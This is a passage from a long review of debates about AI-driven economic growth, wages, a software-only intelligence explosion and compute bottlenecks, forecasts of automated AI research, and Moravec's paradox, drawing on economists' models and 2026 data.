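The maximum gain is higher if tasks can partly replace each other. For a human share f and an elasticity of substitution σ, Erdil and Besiroglu derive a maximum gain of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), assuming that workers move freely. Jones and Tonetti's software example uses (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)), which assumes that everyone's job stays the same. The table applies both formulas to a human share of one tenth.

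| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Maximum output if displaced workers do the remaining work | Maximum output if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | no gain |
| 0.3 | 27 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | about 2,200 times | about 220 times |

The two pairs of economists therefore disagree less about theory than about the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but those measure how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. Part of that substitution happens because businesses hand new tasks to machines, so the elasticity between tasks is probably lower. Jones also has good evidence for weak links. Computing power has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful since 1985, yet information technology's share of American output has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 per cent.

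A ceiling on output also matters less than the time it takes to reach it. A tenfold rise in output over ten years means growth of 26 per cent a year, but over 40 years it means only 6 per cent. In theory the gains should come late, because each automated task leaves fewer and more valuable tasks to automate. If businesses automate 1 per cent of today's tasks every year, growth is slow at first and extremely fast near the end.

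Jones and Tonetti suggest that several tasks may remain human for at least a few decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor replies that general-purpose robots will do such work better than people by about 2030, wherever growth depends on it, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger agrees that weak links will remain, but thinks they will be things like energy rather than human labour. This forecast seems too confident about robots, but the blogger identifies the main point of disagreement. The blogger also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they reflect little of the recent progress in AI.

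Some human work could also survive without limiting growth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In its model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, and output then grows in proportion to computing power. For example, people might still be the only stage actors, but a shortage of actors would not stop anyone from building power stations.

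Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* falls between these extremes. It predicts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. It uses its own model of task automation and stresses how slowly earlier technologies spread. Electricity took almost four decades after the first commercial power station to overtake steam in American industry.

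### Land, energy, regulation and demand

Saving more cannot increase the supply of land, and some other inputs may be almost as hard to expand. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, with the 0.32 elasticity for research, growth still accelerates as long as the inputs that people can build have a combined elasticity above 0.68. Land and other fixed inputs would need an elasticity of nearly a third to prevent this acceleration, and most estimates are far lower.

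The economy also has physical room to grow. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use. Even without any gain in efficiency, output could grow a hundredfold. But the existence of this space and energy doesn't show that the economy could use them quickly. Permits for power lines and railways take years, and an economy growing at 30 per cent a year would need to double its capital every two years and eight months. The nearest precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and reached about 15 per cent in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu find a further doubling of that rate plausible if AI helps with construction, but this is the least secure of their replies.

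Governments could slow automation by limiting large training runs, restricting training data or requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold everywhere for decades, because countries that broke them would gain so much. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, rather than nuclear power, which regulators held back. They also cite England's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated it, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws. This is evidence that rules rarely stop a technology from crossing borders. It is weaker evidence about rules inside a country, such as a requirement that a licensed doctor sign every prescription, because foreign competition cannot easily undermine them.

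People may also prefer to get some services from other people. Computers have long played chess better than any human, but audiences still pay to watch human champions. Erdil and Besiroglu treat such services as another case of tasks that people keep doing. If people insisted on human work for a quarter of all tasks and would accept few substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of one third), output could still rise eightfold. They add that chip production or military strength could grow explosively even if GDP did not.

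"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" considers nine objections and rates each as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. The objections carry more weight together, though several depend on the same elasticity and would tend to succeed or fail together. The paper concludes that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI becomes able to do nearly all human work. That estimate does not cover whether or when such AI will arrive.

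### What would happen to wages

Once an AI worker can do a person's whole job, employers have no reason to pay the person more than the AI would cost. In Restrepo's model, wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. The cheap AI workers that make growth explosive therefore also keep wages low.

Until then, automation can raise wages, because people become the weak links and scarce work pays well. Jones gives the example of radiologists. AI has learned to read scans, but radiologists do much else, and there are now more of them, on higher pay. Ride-hailing drivers are in a worse position because a self-driving car does their entire job. The long-run outcome depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, labour's share of income eventually rises towards 100 per cent if 3 per cent of tasks always need people, but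 it falls to zero if machines can do everything.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers this last case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. With the production function used above, that is

wage = 0.6 × A × (K / L)^0.4

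If AI multiplies the workforce by 100 while capital such as factories and roads stays the same, wages fall by 84 per cent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages recover completely. But if production also depends on land, which is in fixed supply, with an elasticity of 0.1 taken from capital's share, the same hundredfold increase in workers and capital leaves wages 37 per cent lower. Productivity must then rise by 58 per cent to restore them.

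Barnett thinks new technology may well raise productivity enough to keep wages up for many years, but it cannot do so for ever. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation runs out, land and energy will be the scarce inputs, and competition will push wages down towards the cost of running an AI worker, which could be less than a person needs for food. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century.

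Economists often answer such fears with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett accepts that people could always find something useful to do, but points out that the principle doesn't determine how much they would earn. He is right, so the number of jobs is a poor measure of how workers are faring. The prediction for the next 20 years is much weaker than the long-run argument, because it depends on AI and robots that can do all work, followed by growth so rapid that factories and infrastructure cannot keep up.

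In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while living standards rise, because people also have other sources of income, such as investments. Whether most people would own enough to live on, or could count on governments to share the gains, depends as much on who holds power as on growth.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

American productivity has not yet clearly accelerated. Output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) reported that forecasters had expected 2.8 per cent, after 2.1 per cent in the previous quarter. But quarterly figures are volatile, and over the full year to the third quarter productivity rose by 2.1 per cent,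 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is almost exactly its average since 1987. Manufacturing productivity grew by just 0.3 per cent in the third quarter.

These numbers fit the slow case of Jones and Tonetti, in which growth stays close to 2 per cent until 2040, and are well below the fast case, which starts at more than 4 per cent. The 3 to 9 extra percentage points of growth predicted by Inference Magazine also do not seem to have begun to arrive. But the numbers don't help much in choosing between the more cautious forecasts. Jones and Tonetti cite one estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade and another of 0.7 points, and normal variation from year to year could hide either.

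Ordinary growth today does not refute the argument for explosive growth, which concerns AI that can do nearly all work. In a weak-links economy, where the tasks that are hardest to automate limit total output, growth would look ordinary until late in the process. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models. The United States has about 165 million human workers. If each agent could do a whole job, the American workforce would in effect grow by a fifth at the low end of that estimate and roughly double at the high end, and the change would almost certainly show up in productivity statistics.

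## Whether automated AI research could run away on fixed computing power

The explosive growth described so far needs new chips, power stations and factories. A software-only singularity would need none of these, because each better algorithm they found would let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and on how much researchers can achieve by thinking when they cannot run more experiments.

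### The condition for a runaway

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work a company gets from each unit of computing power, and let E be research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for inventions in general:

growth of S = k × E^λ / S^β

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves, and k is a constant.

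Once AI does all the research, effort depends on the software itself. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. E is then proportional to S, and the formula becomes

growth of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

Each improvement brings the next one sooner if λ is larger than β, but if λ is smaller, progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps rising. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r, so the condition for a runaway is an r above 1. In the long run, each doubling of research input produces r doublings of efficiency.

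Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next three doublings take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the formula gives infinite efficiency 41 months from the start. If r is two-thirds, those three doublings take 17, 24 and 34 months.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The best data come from chess. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test every proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch AI's researchers converted these gains into equivalent computing time and compared them with the number of tests. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could well be above 1.

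Their median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software were all above 1. But each of these estimates relied on a single average rate of progress and a count of published authors, so the researchers gave more weight to chess. For the American economy as a whole, they found a value of only about 0.25, which suggests that returns to research are unusually high in software. Based on this work, the Epoch AI essay calls a software-only singularity "about as likely as not" if research requires only researchers' effort.

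Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added an estimate of r for language models that was well above 1. They doubt their data because they measured research effort by counting papers on language processing, but language models also use ideas from other fields. For example, residual connections, a component of these models, owe much to computer vision. Including academic research might raise r further, because it has probably grown more slowly than research in companies.

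*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate. Jones's formula implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. In Tadepalli's example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this implication, Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks and requires two kinds of progress. AI must use less computing power on the tasks it can already do, so that the same computers can run more AI researchers. It must also learn new tasks quickly enough, or the people doing the remaining ones will limit the pace of research.

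Tadepalli estimates that AI of a given ability becomes about 2.5 times cheaper to run each year, while the number of research staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth rate by that of the second gives an r of 1.07. The second condition looks easier to meet. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would take. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work still left to people. The corresponding return is 3.45.

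When Tadepalli varied all the inputs over plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations, and only the first failed in another 37 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not a probability. The figure includes every simulation with lasting acceleration, however gentle. The table shows how much more efficient software would have to become before the feedback loop alone made progress ten times faster, assuming researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1).

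| Field and source | Central estimate of r | Range | Efficiency gain before progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Epoch AI) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | never |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | about 10^15 times |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | about 70,000 times |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | about 130 times |

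So an r just above 1 would technically produce a runaway, but hardly anyone would notice it.

An r just below 1 wouldn't rule out dramatic progress either, because the number of researchers could jump when AI first takes over the work. Suppose a laboratory replaces 2,000 human researchers with AI equivalent to 200,000. According to the formula, progress would immediately become a hundred times faster. If r were 0.83, progress would then slow down, but it would still be ten times faster than today after software had become about 75,000 times more efficient. The size of the initial jump in speed therefore matters at least as much as r, and that jump would be much smaller if the AI researchers had to wait for chips.

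### The shortage of experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas, but the Epoch AI essay's main objection to a software-only singularity is that this computing power would be scarce. The essay notes that AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress of any software field, and that both now grow three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that software progress depends on experimental compute, though the two could also have grown together for other reasons, such as rising investment.

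The strength of the bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental compute. If it is 0.7 and the two inputs have equal weights, then

pace of research = (0.5 × L^(−0.43) + 0.5 × C^(−0.43))^(−2.33)

where L is the amount of research labour and C is experimental compute, both equal to 1 today. The exponent −0.43 is (0.7 − 1)/0.7, and −2.33 is 1 divided by that. As L grows without limit, the first term shrinks to nothing and the pace approaches 0.5^(−2.33), or about 5. If researchers have a weight of 0.7 and compute 0.3, the limit is 0.3^(−2.33), or about 17. The table gives the pace of research compared with today's.

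| Research labour | Elasticity 0.7, equal weights | Elasticity 0.7, weight of 0.7 on researchers | Elasticity 0.83, equal weights | Elasticity 1, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times as much | 4.5 | 13 | 10 | 32 |
| A million times as much | 5.0 | 16 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 17 | 32 | no limit |

These ceilings limit how fast research goes, but not how far it can eventually get. Once research reaches its ceiling, software keeps improving, but progress slows because ideas get harder to find and adding researchers no longer makes up for it. If r is 1 and the ceiling is 5, progress falls back to today's rate once software is five times more efficient. This may be what the Epoch AI essay means when it predicts that a software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. If efficiency now triples every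 year, the laboratory would make this fivefold gain in about nine months instead of eighteen. But if the ceiling is 17 and r is 1.89, progress stays faster than today's until software is about 200 times more efficient. An elasticity of 0.7 is therefore compatible with either a fivefold or a 200-fold gain before progress slows to today's rate.

The figure of 0.7 is a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval for labour and capital in American manufacturing. The Epoch AI essay uses it as an example and says its authors know of no good estimate for AI research.

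Erdil has another reason to expect a shortage of compute to slow software progress. He argues that most important innovations in AI software seem to work only in large models. A laboratory that could not enlarge its models might therefore run out of improvements to find, however many researchers it had.

### Evidence from AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected figures on wages, staff, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company can easily replace researchers with computing power, it should spend a larger share of its budget on computing as computing becomes cheaper.

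The companies did this, and the resulting elasticity was 2.58, which would make a bottleneck very unlikely. But the leading models also grew enormously during those years, so an experiment on a model of nearly that size took more compute. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments it could support, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

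Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 changes the condition for a runaway:

- If it is above 1, r must be above 1, as before.
- If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by the researchers' share of the research budget must be above 1. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, so r would have to be above 3.
- If it is below 1, a runaway requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

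None of the central estimates of r listed above reaches 3, so even the middle case would prevent a runaway.

Both of Whitfill and Wu's results are fragile. If raw computing power were the right measure, taking the size of the leading models into account should have made no difference. It did, which counts against the estimate of 2.58. But the lower estimate depends on worse data. Their only source for the amount of compute used in research was a press report about OpenAI in 2024, which put spending on research compute at a third of spending on training compute. They applied this ratio to every company and year, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. That number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they were trying to measure.

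### Smarter researchers and cheaper experiments

Tom Davidson answered the bottleneck argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson notes that economists' estimates of the elasticity often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could raise it by a factor of thousands or more. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. A factory might take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

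His strongest argument is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow with S, so the runaway condition is again that r is above 1, whatever the elasticity.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were a serious bottleneck, software progress should have slowed. This argument is good against an elasticity near zero but weaker against one of 0.7, because the number of researchers rose in the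 same period and could have partly made up for the missing experiments. Ho and Whitfill also call the evidence for steady software progress "quite weak".

Estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter. A more talented researcher chooses better experiments, stops hopeless ones early and learns more from each result. In the formula, this has the same effect as extra compute. If better judgement makes every experiment twice as informative, the ceiling rises from 5 to 10. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher in a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times, which exceeds the lower ceiling of 5. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that at least some researchers do not think their work is close to a limit set by chips.

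AI would first need such judgement. Ryan Greenblatt tested this in early 2026 and described the results in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On software engineering (SWE) projects whose results were easy to check, AI agents did work that would have taken a person months. They did much less well when asked to improve an AI system that was already well optimised, making about as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and just over a week, mostly by small adjustments. They were bad at finding good ideas and wasted computing power. Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from using expensive resources more efficiently than the best human experts, though that estimate may already be out of date. Later in 2026, preliminary, unpublished results from P-Zero Research put Claude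 Opus 5 level with human experts in research judgement, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

Speed might also help, since an AI that thinks 50 times faster than a human researcher could plan the next experiment almost as soon as the last one ends. Erdil doubts that AI will be that much faster at first. He estimated in 2025 that computers were about a thousand times faster than people at translation but less than ten times faster at tasks like those done by OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. Faster thinking also wouldn't shorten a training run that takes a month on the available chips.

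Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, mainly because he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. In that range, the bottleneck hardly matters until automated researchers do thousands of times as much work as the human staff did. His estimate is an informed judgement based on conversations with AI researchers and on listing what they could do with unlimited help.

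### What the probabilities cover

Erdil gives a 10 per cent chance of a software-only singularity within a decade, counting only a tenfold acceleration on a nearly fixed stock of compute. He would raise this to about half if his objections failed, so he seems to give them roughly an 80 per cent chance of holding. His estimate excludes a fivefold acceleration, which could still put one company far ahead of its competitors, and an acceleration that depends on rapidly expanding chip production.

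Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that compute bottlenecks will not prevent a software explosion, which he defines as a gain in effective training compute of at least 100,000 times in less than a year without new hardware. Efficiency now grows three- to fourfold a year, so such a gain would require about eight to ten times today's pace, which is close to Erdil's threshold. But Davidson's definition requires that pace to last until the whole gain is complete, and he gives no date by which the explosion must happen. Davidson's and Erdil's forecasts overlap, and Davidson says he is not sure whether he disagrees with Epoch's authors about the final probability.

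### Data and better chips

Erdil expects a shortage of data as well as compute. Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data, so a software explosion would not need an ever-growing supply of data. This is true of progress that makes AI learn more efficiently, but nobody knows how much past software progress came from better training data instead. Ho and Whitfill say a software explosion could be less likely if most past progress came from better data.

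The stock of computing power might not stay fixed either. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes the feedback loop in AI software from two others, one in which AI improves chip technology and one in which it expands chip production. With better designs, a factory could produce more computing power from the same number of wafers. Erdil and Barnett agree that AI could speed up the supply of chips, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor industry and probably in the industries that supply it. That seems right for new chip factories, which need buildings, machines and materials from thousands of firms, but less clearly right for new chip designs, which a few companies produce largely on computers. A loop through chip design would be slower than one in software alone, because factories would still need months to make the chips,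 but it could begin well before AI had automated most of the economy.

### How much AI speeds up research in 2026

AI already speeds up research at AI labs, but estimates of the gain differ widely. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that AI made their coding about four times as fast on average, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. Their estimate is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI tools help them. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

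Tests of particular research skills show rapid improvement. *Automating AI Research* (Clark 2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, collects many of them. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI system has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. AI does less well at PostTrainBench, which involves improving a small language model by further training. By April 2026 the best systems scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions made by human researchers.

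All these results concern the premise that AI can do researchers' work. They provide almost no evidence about the bottleneck. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, the survey's figure, and becomes four times as fast. The researcher then gets through the whole job 1.6 times as fast. With equal weights on labour and compute, the pace of research rises by 25 per cent if the elasticity is 0.7 and by 26 per cent if it is 1, a difference no laboratory could detect. With a thousand times as much research labour, research would be 4.5 times as fast at the lower elasticity and 32 times as fast at the higher one.

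For the same reason, the Epoch AI essay's point that decades of better programming tools have caused no explosion in research is weak evidence for a low elasticity. Making researchers a few times more productive at one part of the job would not have caused an explosion at any of the elasticities in the table. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing the bottleneck directly by giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and counting the useful improvements they find. They would also test whether algorithms that work in small models still work in large ones, which bears on Erdil's argument about scale. Only a few companies could afford to run these tests on the largest models.

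### Forecasts of automated AI research

In early 2026, some forecasters began to expect AI to take over AI research sooner. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, each moved their dates for automated coding more than a year earlier, mainly because AI was completing longer programming tasks sooner than they had expected. Their next update changed the dates only slightly. Greenblatt almost doubled his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

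| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | median of mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | The same | median of mid-2030 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | The leading company would rather lose everyone who works on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020 | 30 per cent by the end of 2028, median of early 2031 |
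| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Losing all those people would slow progress by only about 5 per cent | about 26 per cent by the end of 2028 |
| Clark | AI could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement | more than 60 per cent by the end of 2028 |

The milestones differ a lot, since a company that prefers AI to its engineers may still need people to decide which experiments to run. Clark's forecast is the most aggressive, and it relies on his view that the field advances mostly by enlarging a working system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He thinks AI cannot yet produce radically new ideas, but if the field does advance this way, AI could do most of the work without being very creative. Enlarging a system takes more compute, though, so Clark's view also supports Erdil's view that researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon get stuck.

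These forecasts mainly challenge Erdil's first objection to a software-only singularity, that a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general. His objection about experimental compute could hold even if Clark's date is right. Greenblatt does estimate the pace of progress after automation. If AI reaches his first milestone before 2035, he expects it to surpass the best human experts at essentially all computer work about 1.75 years later. This is far quicker than Erdil expects, but slower than the few months in the fastest versions of the research-first picture.

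## Moravec's paradox and the skills machines acquire last

Erdil thinks that a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as office work in general, and that the first AI systems able to do such work will be slow and expensive. Both views draw on Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills which come easily to people are often the hardest to build into machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, which quotes this passage, adds the example of a chess-playing robot, for which moving the pieces is harder than choosing the moves.

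Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He called conscious reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it works only because much older, mostly unconscious skills of sensing and moving support it. According to You On AI's *Moravec's Paradox*, he was sure machines would master perception once computers were powerful enough.

### Old skills and scarce data

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, developed the evolutionary explanation in more detail. By his figures, a record of every connection in the brain would need about 250,000 times as much space as the human genome. Evolution therefore could not specify finished skills in the brain. It could only improve how the brain learns, along with organs such as the eyes. These improvements are greatest for skills that helped animals survive and reproduce and that are old, since natural selection is slow.

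Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while abstract reasoning is too recent. Communication is old, but Erdil thinks selection did little to improve it, because being good at it helps little when everyone else is bad at it. This would explain why computers exchange information so much faster than people do.

People underestimate how hard it is to see and move because almost everyone does both well. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. Erdil's rule of thumb, based on such differences, is that the larger the gap between an average person and the best people with the same amount of training, the sooner AI is likely to take over a task.

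A rival explanation is that AI learns whatever it has plenty of examples of. Language models learned from the text of the internet, and there is no comparable record of how hands move. The history of computer vision supports this explanation. Vision evolved long before language, yet software matched people at outlining objects in photographs in the 2010s, years before any chatbot could hold a fluent conversation.

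Some recent successes in robotics also came from more data. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges admits that he wildly underestimated what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations. A person guides the robot through each task hundreds of times by remote control, and a model learns to imitate the recordings.

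The two explanations are compatible, and Erdil uses both. Evolution may have given people a way to learn movements from very few examples, and machines without it would need far more. Similarly, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, says in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* that people adjust after one or two mistakes, while robots learn much less efficiently.

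But the explanations lead to different forecasts. If robots mainly lack data, progress depends on how much companies spend on paying people to record more. If the main problem is how robots learn, each new task will need its own expensive recordings until researchers find a better algorithm.

### What Erdil predicted

In his 2024 article, Erdil used the paradox to predict which work AI would automate relatively early:

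- The abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research. The skill is new and people differ widely in it. High-quality data is scarce, but he expected companies to buy or generate enough.
- Software engineering, for the same reasons and because far more examples of it exist.
- Novels, music and digital art, where it does not matter to the audience that the artist is human.
- Large parts of senior management. Here he expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them, because of law, custom and a severe shortage of data.

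Erdil expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because it demands dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but that alone does not protect their jobs, which he thinks need no complex perception or movement.

The prediction about software has held up well. Greenblatt found that by early 2026, AI agents could complete months' worth of programming when the results were easy to check. But this doesn't show whether a skill's evolutionary age or the amount of data available matters more, because programming is a recent skill with an enormous supply of examples. Large-scale management would be a better test, as it is recent but poorly documented. Erdil's item about science covers only abstract reasoning, which is one part of a researcher's job.

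### From the body to agency

By 2025 Erdil was also applying the paradox to office work. He expected AI to become slower and more expensive as it took on tasks that require acting on its own, combining text with images and sound, and keeping track of a lot of information. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast in which he took part, describes agency and common sense as the practical skills that remain difficult for AI despite its progress in reasoning.

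The extension is plausible because an animal looking for food has to pursue one aim for hours, use several senses at once and change course when something goes wrong. Evolution could have been improving these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. But it isn't obvious that a six-month software project depends on the same abilities as a hunt. Erdil himself had described large-scale management, which consists largely of long projects, as a new skill that people are particularly bad at. By that reasoning, AI should overtake people at long projects fairly soon.

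Recovery from mistakes is easiest to observe in robots. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which language models controlled robot arms. When the system had a record of its previous actions, it put blocks into a box in all four layouts the researchers tried. Without the record, it succeeded in only two, and in the other two it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement.

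In another trial, the researchers stopped telling the system how far each movement had missed its target. The number of decisions per task rose from about 17 to 36, and the average time from 33 minutes to 58. The trials were few, but they show how much a system's ability to recover depends on the memory and feedback its designers give it.

### The shrinking advantage

If the paradox holds, computers should have a huge advantage at tasks the brain is badly designed for and a small one at tasks it is well designed for. Erdil's 2025 estimates fit this pattern. He thought computers might be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at the work Deep Research does.

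These rough orders of magnitude are easy to reproduce. A model that writes 80 words a second is about 1,000 times faster than a translator who produces 300 words an hour. A system that finishes a report in half an hour is only eight times faster than a person who would take four hours. Much of the difference between these speedups arises because an agent writes many tokens, or short pieces of text, as reasoning before each action.

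Robots extend the series to values below one. RoboDojo-RC, a test on real robots, includes some especially hard tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of these, at about 30 minutes and $115 per success. Most of that time and money goes to failed attempts, since a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12.

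So Erdil seems right about tasks that AI has only just become able to do. His claim is less informative about what happens a year or two later, because costs have been falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, for example, a model could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

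Prices fell fastest just after AI first reached a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If prices for agentic work fell the same way, an agent that cost as much as a person in its first year would cost a small fraction of that in its second.

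Roodman (2026) explains in *The plunging price of thought* that the five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill. Moravec's paradox predicts that computers will do best in these fields, so the benchmarks are a poor test of Erdil's claim about other fields, where progress may not follow the same course. Even within mathematics, costs fall at different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

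Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall using about 21,000 advertised prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used enough extra tokens to offset the lower price per token. The two estimates probably differ partly because Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that could reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the annual fall by about two-thirds.

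The table shows how long, at each of these rates, an AI system that costs ten times as much as a person would take to cost the same.

| Measure | Annual fall in cost | Time to become ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, average (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 11 months |
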